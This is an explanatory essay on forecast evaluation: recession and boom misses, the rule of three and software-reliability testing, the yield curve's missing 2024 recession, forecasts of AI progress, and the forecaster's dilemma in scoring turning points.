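An and colleagues identify 175 booms in their sample, defined as years in which growth was more than one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) above the country's average. As with recessions, the forecasts started close to the average for all years and began to move away from it around the middle of the year before the boom. In December of the boom year, they were still about 1.5 points too low. Zarnowitz's article *Has Macro Forecasting Failed?* describes the same pattern in the United States, where forecasters underestimated growth in the strong years of 1983–84 and 1988 and greatly overestimated it in 1982.

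Forecasters also miss booms, which is a problem for any explanation that depends on a special reluctance to predict recessions, because nobody gets into trouble for alarming people by predicting a boom. A general fear of standing apart from the crowd could still explain why forecasters miss both. An and colleagues take the missed booms as support for the view that forecasters lack information rather than incentives, and as a hint that they are slow to absorb news of any kind.

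Forecasters miss recessions even when no unpredictable crisis causes them, though such a crisis can make the miss larger. When An and colleagues excluded recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, the results hardly changed. This is consistent with the earlier finding that errors were largest after banking crises, because the exclusion covered a different set of crises.

A model that always returns to normal is hard to distinguish from a forecaster who has no information, since both will predict average growth a year ahead. The two should differ once conditions have changed. In a paper on imperfect knowledge and unpredictability, the econometrician David Hendry explains that standard equilibrium models fail when the underlying distributions shift, and that simpler methods with no causal theory can then forecast better. A model built around the old average keeps predicting a return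 to it, while a forecast that next quarter will resemble this one also misses the turn but starts to adjust one quarter later.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If a central bank believes a recession warning and cuts interest rates in time, the economy keeps growing and the warning is counted as a false alarm. This can't explain much of the record, because the April consensus had only eight false alarms, compared with 148 misses.

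Forecasters who expect the central bank to prevent a recession will predict growth from the start, so they won't raise a false alarm. Suppose they foresee half of all coming recessions and policymakers prevent every one of those. The only recessions left will be the ones nobody foresaw, and the forecasters will seem to have no skill. Policy is surely less effective than that, but any success it has will remove foreseeable recessions from the record and make forecasters look worse than they are. Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone how large this effect is.

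### A forecaster with no career to protect

The best-supported explanation for misses a year ahead is that forecasters lack the information to predict a recession, so their best single forecast is close to normal growth. Slow updating adds to the error and probably matters most as the downturn approaches. The evidence on booms is consistent with models pulling forecasts toward a steady state, but also with a lack of information. Incentives have the weakest support as a cause of errors in the consensus, though they clearly affect individual forecasters.

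Most of this would also apply to a machine. A system trained to minimise squared error learns to report the expected value, as AI weather models that forecast an average do, so it would also predict 2.25% growth in the example. In the model that Laster and colleagues propose, every forecaster does this when forecasters are rewarded only for accuracy. Replacing people with such machines would remove the publicity seekers who sometimes predict recessions, but the average forecast would still miss recessions as often. Training that penalised false alarms more heavily than misses could affect a machine much as fear of embarrassment affects people.

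The evidence on whether machines update slowly is mixed. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave language models 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a relevant news item, and compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in a human crowd's. The models often moved in the right direction but by far too little. If human crowds are also slow to update, the true shortfall was even larger. However, the models were very small, with at most eight billion parameters.

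*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tested AI models by showing each one 40 values from a simulated series and asking it to forecast the next two. The larger, more advanced models made short-term forecasts close to the rational answer, while smaller ones had biases like those of people. But each series followed one fixed rule throughout, so the experiment did not test forecasts at turning points.

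In a live test, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four language models with web search make hourly estimates of 16 American economic indicators until each was officially released. Over six months, the models were about as accurate overall as professional economists, although results varied widely between indicators. Their revisions coincided with important economic news, which is some evidence against slow updating. But each estimate was for a period that was ending or already over, so the test shows little about whether the models could predict a recession.

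## How much does a clean record prove?

A six-month test gives a forecaster few chances to fail badly, so even a record with no failures may prove little. How much it proves depends on the number of separate trials in the record, which is often far smaller than the number of forecasts.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has handled *n* cases without a failure, and each case had the same chance *p* of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely, so the record is evidence against high rates. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate for which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

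(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* cases with no failures, is about 3/*n*. This approximation is called the rule of three.

After 300 cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time would still get through 300 cases without a failure about once in 20 attempts. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 clean cases aren't enough to establish that. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases.

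### Separate trials and similar conditions

The calculation multiplies the chances for each case, which is valid only if the cases are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the odds for another. Suppose the 300 cases came in 30 batches of ten, and all the cases in a batch succeed or fail together because they rely on the same data. The record then contains only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%.

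Usually the cases in a batch are only partly linked. If each batch has *m* cases, and the correlation between any two cases in a batch is ρ, a common approximation is:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 cases are worth about 107 independent ones, and the limit is about 2.8%.

Economic forecasts are much more closely linked than that. Forecasts made in March and April use nearly the same data about the same economy, and a decade may include only one recession. Ten years of correct monthly recession forecasts would then be a single trial of the ability to predict recessions. If they were 120 independent trials, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 2.5% with 95% confidence. With one success in one trial, the failure rate could be as high as 95% at the same confidence level.

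The rule of three also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. If 2% of the 300 cases were turning points, the record includes six, and six successes are consistent with a failure rate at turning points of up to 39%. If none were turning points, the record puts no upper limit on that rate.

Software engineers have the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability always depends on the environment it runs in. An operating system that is dependable at one site can be troublesome at another, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one.

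### Proving that failures are very rare

Some systems have to be so reliable that nobody can test them for long enough to confirm it. A common requirement for critical equipment in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this requirement leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

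They calculate what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for *t*₀ hours without failing:

chance of running another *t* hours without failure = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50% chance that the program will run for another 1,000 without failing. The same chance of a billion more hours would require a billion clean hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. A shorter test is enough only for someone who was already confident. If an engineer tests a program for 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably run for a million, the engineer already had nearly all of that confidence before the test began.

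Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In tests of one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

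In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Engineers might hope to avoid this by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority's answer on each run. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure in any given hour is then about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Testing can't determine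 the true figure, because joint failures would have to be as rare as the system failures that were too rare to measure.

There is also good reason to doubt that the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably difficult and the other versions are more likely to fail too. Experiments have found that using several versions improves reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

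Driverless cars have an easier safety target than airliners, but proving by driving that they meet it is still hard. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles the cars would need to drive, using the 2013 rates for American drivers as the standard. Those rates were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
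|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

(The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the difference.)

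The first row comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. A clean record of a few million miles is therefore decent evidence about crashes but almost none about deaths. A fleet of 2,500 cars could drive 275 million miles in six months, but a company probably wouldn't have that many cars until it had opened the service to the public.

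Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message still held two decades later. They added that it was not a fixed numerical limit, as some readers had thought, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheaper computers had made it possible to run far more simulated tests. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

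Littlewood and Strigini think that when the evidence supports only limited confidence in a system, regulators can keep it out of service or openly accept a higher risk, but shouldn't treat the requirement as met. They reject the argument, which some people drew from the 1993 result, that regulators should certify systems without proof because proof is impossible.

### The recession that never came

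The yield curve compares interest rates on government debt of different lengths. Long-term rates are usually higher than short-term ones, and the curve is inverted when short-term rates are higher. An inversion could plausibly come before a recession because investors who expect a slump also expect the central bank to cut short-term rates, and this pulls down long-term rates today.

*Why does the yield-curve slope predict recessions?* (Benzoni, Chyruk and Kelley, 2018) shows that the yield curve inverted, with two-year rates rising above ten-year rates, before every American recession since the 1970s. By 2020, inversions had preceded eight recessions in a row. In August 2022, the Chicago Fed's *Monetary Policy, Inflation Outlook, and Recession Probabilities* called an inverted curve "a powerful near-term predictor of recessions". The curve was strongly inverted by the end of that year, and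 models fitted to data from before 2020 gave a high probability of a recession in 2023 or 2024, but none occurred.

Eight out of eight was weaker evidence than it looked. A signal that is right only 69% of the time has about a 5% chance of being right eight times in a row (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The count is also a share of recessions, so it measures how often a recession came without an inversion before it. Investors looking at an inverted curve in 2022 needed to know how often an inversion was a false alarm.

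Suppose, generously, that the record on false alarms was also perfect, with eight inversions and eight recessions. For an observer who starts with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance of another success after *n* straight successes at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For eight successes that is 90%, which leaves a 10% chance of failure next time. After eight successes in nine, the same reasoning gives 82%, and the lower limit falls from 69% to 57%. The missing recession is therefore a reason to trust the yield curve somewhat less, and a much stronger reason to distrust anyone who thought eight successes made the next one nearly certain.

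Chinn and Kucko (2014) had already found, in *The Predictive Power of the Yield Curve across Countries and Time*, that the yield curve predicted economic activity less well in the second half of their sample, although it seemed to recover before the Great Recession. A count of correctly predicted recessions doesn't show this kind of decline until a prediction fails.

### Explaining the failure or fitting it

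Menzie Chinn and Laurent Ferrara re-examined the yield curve's recession signal in a 2026 paper, which Chinn summarises in Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026). They measured how much of the variation between recession and non-recession months the yield curve explained, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure was 0.33 on pre-2020 data and 0.26 on the full sample.

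They then tried adding other variables. The term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term debt, made no appreciable difference. Adding the expected change in unemployment left the overall fit about the same and brought the estimated chance of a recession in 2024 below the 40% threshold, but that version also missed the recession of 2008–09.

The debt service ratio, the share of income that households and businesses spend on debt payments, made a large difference. Adding it raised the explained variation to 0.57 and removed the false alarm. On this account, high short-term rates did less damage than usual because debt payments took up a smaller share of income.

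A variable added after a forecast fails may explain the failure or merely fit it. The blogger New Deal democrat (2024) raised this worry about the debt service ratio in *Why has the inverted yield curve failed?* and called for either a reason based on economic fundamentals or a testable prediction. With so few recessions, a useless variable can fit the record by chance. Suppose it has a 50% chance of pointing the right way in each of four episodes, such as three past recessions and the predicted one that never came. It then has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If researchers try five such variables, there is a 28% chance that at least one will get all four right.

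Chinn and Ferrara have better evidence than that, though. Claudio Borio and colleagues proposed the debt service ratio in 2020. Chinn and Ferrara tested it in *The Predictive Power of the Term Spread and Financial Variables* (2024), before anyone knew how 2024 would turn out, and found that it improved the fit in many cases. When they fitted the 2026 version only to data from before 2020, it identified the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09 and gave no false alarm for 2024. It missed the 2020 recession, but a financial indicator shouldn't be expected to predict a pandemic. So they didn't invent the variable to explain the failure, although the failure is probably why it is now getting so much attention.

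*Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?*, a guest post on Econbrowser, reports a stricter kind of test. It fits models for the United States and seven other countries to data through 2021, then scores their forecasts from 2022 to early 2026. The yield curve still had some predictive value, especially when combined with measures of debt. But the United States had no recession in those years, so a model that always put the probability of recession there at zero would have had a perfect Brier score for that country.

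The yield curve may still predict recessions better than the alternatives at long range. Coe and Vahey (2025), in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, checked its forecasts up to the end of 2023 and found that it still did relatively well at the longer horizons covered by the Philadelphia Fed's survey. That is a low bar, since the survey's forecasts barely distinguish recessions from expansions a year ahead.

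The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has an algorithm that searches for predictors openly and on a much larger scale. Chalaux, Turner and Cassimon describe the 2025 version, nicknamed Doombot, in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds to Assess Recession Risks in OECD Countries*. It tests many combinations of variables for each of 20 countries and keeps only equations that fit well, have statistically significant variables and point in a sensible direction. The last test could rule out, for example, an equation in which a credit boom makes a later recession less likely. The algorithm then averages the predictions of many equations, which makes it less dependent on any one equation that fits by luck.

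A search this wide is bound to find some combinations that fit the past by accident, so good fit alone would prove very little. The OECD team therefore tested the algorithm on periods not used for fitting. They used the GDP figures available at the time, because later revisions can make a forecaster look more skilled. For seven countries, the figures available in June 2008 did not show a fall in output that appeared in later data. Using the later data would have raised the estimated recession risk in those countries by 15 to 30 percentage points.

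In these tests, averaging many equations predicted recessions better than using one, and did about as well as popular machine-learning methods. All the methods were much better at predicting recessions in the next four quarters than in the four after that. The results give some indirect support to the debt explanation, because credit and house prices were the most useful predictors at longer range.

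Testing on 20 countries gives more evidence than testing on one, but not 20 times as much, because many countries fell into recession together in 2008 and 2009. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a single global crisis. The designers also knew about that crisis when they chose their methods, and no test on past data can fully correct for that.

### Good records on other questions

People also use a record earned on one kind of question to judge forecasts about another. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probabilities each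 group gave to the AI outcomes that later happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
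| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. All four outcomes had a common cause, faster AI progress than expected, so it is fairer to treat them as close to one surprise, to which the superforecasters had given a chance of about one in ten. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. Even one surprise at one in ten is a bad result, but it doesn't show that their judgement about AI was worthless.

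Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Caution seems to have helped the superforecasters on other topics, such as green technology, where both groups were too optimistic but the experts were more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. A forecaster who expects slow change will be right on most questions, just as one who predicts economic growth will be right in most years.

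Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. It also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so the scores can't show whose view of those risks is right.

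The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed a larger panel about AI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score 60% or more by 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, a writer on AI who took part in the panel, had expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath in September 2026.

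AI researchers have made the same mistake. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, as Todd notes.

Forecasts one year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* identifies only one clear miss by the median forecast, which was 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* concludes that forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. As with GDP, people who are roughly right about next year can be far off about later years.

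Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that by spring 2026, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. The survey also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median superforecaster said 3.5 hours and the median expert 3.4. Despite the forecasters' earlier revisions, a new model nearly matched both forecasts before the survey closed in May, reaching three hours and six minutes.

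Larger revisions came in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had estimated how much AI would be speeding up AI research by then. The testing organisation METR then published estimates for the AI company Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports similar warnings from experts that superintelligent AI could come as soon as 2027.

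Revising a forecast quickly after a surprise is better than taking months, as economic forecasters often do, but it doesn't show that the new forecast is right. This one rests heavily on an uncertain estimate from METR, which thought Anthropic's overall progress was about twice its historical rate but said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

The group estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025, and Todd ranks that scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. This record is a good reason to take the new forecast seriously. But the scenario's many correct details all depend on the same fast trend continuing, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes.

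## Should forecasters be judged on turning points alone?

Scoring turning points separately can reveal failures that an average over mostly calm years hides. This is useful as long as the calm years still count, because forecasters graded only on recessions would do best by predicting one every year.

### Splitting the record

Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, tested several models on American output growth from 1992 to 2011, using only data that forecasters would have had at the time. They scored forecasts for recessions and expansions separately. The models typically made larger errors in recessions. The elaborate models' advantage over a simple autoregression, which predicts a variable from its own recent values, appeared mostly in recessions. In expansions they were often no better, and sometimes worse.

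*Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters* (Siliverstovs and Wochner, 2020) extended this to 216 American indicators, from employment to exchange rates. It used data from 1960 to 2018 and scored forecasts for 1985 onwards. Its factor model condensed about 100 series into five common factors and added these to an autoregression. The table gives the share of indicators for which the factor model had a smaller root mean squared error than the autoregression alone.

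| Quarters ahead | All quarters | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 38.9% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 45.8% | 25.0% | 63.0% |
| 4 | 47.7% | 24.5% | 69.4% |

Over all quarters, neither model looks clearly better. But the factor model was usually worse in expansions and better in recessions, which would matter a lot to someone choosing a model for a crisis.

The number of indicators makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The scored period includes only three recessions, and many of the indicators move together, so the 216 results are far from independent.

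### When a few quarters decide the average

An average can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding a model's weaker performance in calm periods. In forecasts of hours worked in American businesses one quarter ahead, the factor model's error was 10% lower than the autoregression's overall. It was 44% lower in recessions but 3% higher in expansions. The factor model therefore had the better average even though it did worse in the expansions that made up most of the period.

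These figures also reveal how heavily recessions count. Let *s* be the share of the autoregression's total squared error that came from recession quarters. Then:

0.899² = *s* × 0.560² + (1 − *s*) × 1.030²

The three squared numbers are the factor model's error divided by the autoregression's, first overall, then in recessions, then in expansions. Solving for *s* gives about 0.34, so recessions produced about a third of the total squared error, although the economy was in recession for only about one month in 12.

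Recessions count so heavily because squaring the errors gives large misses extra weight. A hit rate counts every miss equally, so calm periods dominate it, as they did for the hypothetical System A.

Siliverstovs and Wochner treat the overall figure as misleading because it favours a model that is worse most of the time. Whether that is a fault depends on the user. A company that can tolerate many small errors but not a large one should choose the factor model, while one that needs a good forecast in an ordinary quarter should choose the autoregression. Neither company can tell from the overall figure alone which model suits it.

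In *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026), the economist Philippe Goulet Coulombe rates forecasting models with the Sharpe ratio, a measure from finance that divides an investment's average return by how much the return varies. For a forecasting model, the return is the improvement over a benchmark. A model that improves on the benchmark steadily can therefore rate much higher than one that has the same average improvement but achieves it in bursts.

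The Sharpe ratio is useful to someone who wants a dependable model, but it is a poor guide to performance at turning points. The ratio is lower when a model's gains over the benchmark are uneven, so it penalizes a model that improves on the benchmark only in recessions, even though a recession may be when the user most needs the improvement.

### Rankings that reversed after COVID

A model that does well in one upheaval may still fail in the next. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) compares forecasts of six American economic variables before and after the pandemic. The earlier period, from 2007 to 2019, included the Great Recession. The later one began in 2021 or 2022, depending on the variable, and ended in early 2025.

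The table shows the typical error of three kinds of forecast divided by that of a simple autoregression, so a number below 1 means the forecast was more accurate than the autoregression. LGB+, Goulet Coulombe's own method, combines decision trees with straight-line relationships. Kernel ridge regression is a flexible way of fitting curves, and the survey is the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters.

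| Forecast | LGB+, before → after | Kernel ridge, before → after | Survey, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1 quarter ahead | 0.67 → 1.39 | 1.29 → 3.11 | 1.07 → 1.15 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters ahead | 0.87 → 1.56 | 1.30 → 2.00 | 0.91 → 0.49 |
| Output growth, 1 quarter ahead | 0.91 → 1.07 | 0.84 → 1.11 | 0.90 → 1.20 |
| Output growth, 4 quarters ahead | 1.04 → 0.61 | 0.94 → 0.67 | 0.93 → 0.76 |
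| Inflation, 2 quarters ahead | 0.91 → 1.02 | 0.94 → 0.70 | 0.76 → 1.29 |

Goulet Coulombe concludes that most models that did well before COVID did badly after it, and vice versa. LGB+'s unemployment errors were a third lower than the autoregression's over a period that included the worst recession in decades, but 39% higher after that period.

He describes the professional survey as the exception, apart from its inflation forecasts. That is true of unemployment a year ahead but not of output growth one quarter ahead, for which the survey's errors went from 10% below the autoregression's to 20% above.

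Many of the models failed because, much like the yield curve, they predicted a recession after the 2022 interest rate rises. Only the survey did not. Goulet Coulombe attributes the survey's success to judgement and up-to-date information. However, professional forecasters hardly ever predict recessions, so they were likely to be right when an expected recession didn't come. This one episode can't show whether the survey was right because of good judgement or because of that habit.

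The later period is also short, with only 13 quarters for output and unemployment. The autoregression did badly on unemployment after the pandemic, so the ratios are a poor measure of how good the forecasts were in absolute terms. The reversal is still a good reason against choosing a model because it did well in one crisis.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose the chance of a recession is 12% every year, and no forecaster can know more than that. An honest forecaster says 12% each year, while an alarmist always says 80%. The table shows their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

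| | Recession years | Other years | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster (12%) | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.106 |
| Alarmist (80%) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.568 |

In a recession year, the honest forecaster, who gives a 12% chance of recession, scores (1 − 0.12)² = 0.77, and the alarmist, who gives 80%, scores (1 − 0.80)² = 0.04, where lower is better. Over all years, the honest forecaster averages 0.12 × 0.774 + 0.88 × 0.014 = 0.106. The alarmist's average is more than five times as high, but the alarmist looks much better if only recession years are counted. Someone who always said 100% would look better still, with a perfect score of zero in those years.

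Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). They point out that the public often examines forecasts only after a disaster, which makes it worthwhile to always predict disaster.

Forecasters who don't predict a disaster can face severe consequences. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter because they had not warned the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. A seismologist who watched that trial would have a strong reason to warn the public after every tremor.

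Lerch and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part. The outcomes have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the predictable part accounts for a third of their variance. The perfect forecast equals the predictable part, and the unconditional forecast is always zero. The extremist forecast is the perfect forecast plus 2.5.

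| Forecast | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecast is about ten times worse than the perfect one overall, but it is the best of the three on the highest outcomes, because extreme outcomes are usually due in large part to luck. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part is only 0.67 on average, so the perfect forecast is on average 1.33 too low and the extremist forecast 1.17 too high.

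The result depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part of the outcomes large enough, the perfect forecast also scored best on the extreme outcomes. The dilemma should therefore be worse for recession forecasts made a year ahead, when forecasters have little information, than for those made once a recession is under way.

Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in real data on American growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. They compared four models using a score that measures how well a whole forecast distribution fits the outcome. Over all quarters, the best model for both variables was an autoregression whose coefficients and volatility could change over time. When they kept only the quarters in which output grew by less than 0.1%, about a tenth of the total, an ordinary autoregression with fixed coefficients came first. In forecasts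 four quarters ahead, the flexible model scored 8% better than the ordinary one over all quarters but 11% worse over the low-growth quarters.

The ordinary model generally gave wider ranges for future growth. That probably helped it on the extreme quarters, because wider ranges put more probability on extreme outcomes in every quarter.

The inflation results were stranger. In the quarters with the highest inflation, the model that ranked last overall at the shortest horizon ranked first. All four models also appeared to predict inflation four quarters ahead better than inflation in the current quarter. Forecasters are unlikely to know more about next year than about this quarter, so this suggests that selecting only those quarters distorted the scores.

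Splitting a record into recessions and expansions carries some of the same risk, because the NBER's committee sets the dates after seeing what happened. A model that merely forecasts lower growth than another will tend to be more accurate in recessions and less accurate in expansions. The factor model that Siliverstovs and Wochner tested had this pattern for about 45% of the indicators.

Measuring errors across all quarters helps to distinguish skill from pessimism. Four quarters ahead, the factor model's error for output growth was 24% lower than the autoregression's in recessions, 23% higher in expansions and 9% lower overall. One quarter ahead, its error was 23% lower in recessions but 2% higher overall, so the recession result at that horizon is weak evidence of skill.

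### Choosing the cases beforehand

Evaluators can still concentrate on dangerous periods if they choose those periods by what people knew at the time rather than by the outcome. Suppose tight credit raises the chance of a recession from 12% to 30%. An evaluator could then score the forecasts for every year that began with tight credit, whether or not a recession followed.

| Forecast in tight-credit years | Average Brier score |
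|---|---|
| 30% (noticed the warning sign) | 0.210 |
| 12% (repeated the base rate) | 0.242 |
| 80% (the alarmist) | 0.460 |

The honest forecaster who noticed the warning sign now ranks first and the alarmist last. Scoring only recession years would have reversed their order, because it leaves out the 70% of tight-credit years without a recession.

Evaluators can also group cases by the forecast, which is also known beforehand. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains this with supermarket sales. The forecasts for the day's best-selling items will usually have been too low, even if the forecasts as a whole were calibrated. Items that sold nothing must all have had forecasts that were too high, because nobody forecasts negative sales. To check the forecasts fairly, managers can take all the items with a forecast of, say, five sales and see whether they sold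 five on average.

The alarmist fails this check because recessions followed only 12% of the 80% forecasts. The check measures only calibration, so evaluators also need a score that rewards discrimination, such as the Brier score.

Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, developed a formal test for whether one model beats another only in certain conditions. In its simplest form, the test fits this equation:

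expected difference in loss = μ + θ × *G*

The loss is any measure of error the user chooses, such as squared error. *G* is 1 when an observable variable, such as an index of financial conditions, is at or above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If μ and θ are both zero, the two models are equally good in all conditions. If μ is zero but θ is not, one model is better only when the index is at or above the threshold. The method estimates the threshold from the data, so researchers don't have to guess what counts as tight credit.

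Odendahl and colleagues applied the test to forecasts of American industrial production from 1971 to 2019. Forecasts using job vacancies and new orders for durable goods beat a simple benchmark when financial conditions were tight. They also tested whether the yield curve could predict stock returns. It did not help on average, but it beat the benchmark when economic growth was low. Tests that did not allow forecast performance to vary with economic conditions failed to detect this.

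This method still involves some hindsight, because it picks the threshold that best fits past data. A stricter evaluator would fix the threshold first and score only later forecasts. Selecting by financial conditions also leaves out recessions that begin when credit is easy, as the pandemic recession did in 2020. The selected cases are a useful addition to the full record but can't replace it.

### People who called the last crisis

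People make the same mistake about individual forecasters when they admire someone for predicting an extreme event. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting such an event can be a sign of poor judgement. As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, extreme outcomes are very rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to a few signals predict them more often, so they are more likely to get one right.

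Suppose 90 forecasters are careful and 10 are excitable, and half of the excitable ones predict a crisis in any given year. If a crisis comes and only 1% of the careful forecasters predicted it, about one careful forecaster and five excitable ones will have been right, so most of the correct predictions will have come from excitable forecasters. But if the signs were clear enough for 60% of the careful forecasters to predict the crisis, 54 of the 59 correct predictions will be theirs. A correct prediction therefore suggests that a forecaster is excitable only when the event was hard to predict.

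Denrell and Fang supported their model with two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal. Among the newspaper's forecasters, those who did well on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked, described forecasters who had big successes by going against the crowd as the worst "over the long term".

That claim is too strong, because the data covered only three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, objected that the period, mid-2002 to mid-2005, was short and old, and asked whether the researchers had chosen it selectively. The American economy was also expanding throughout. The "extreme" outcomes were unusual only by the standards of those three years, so the study provides little direct evidence about people who predict a financial crisis.

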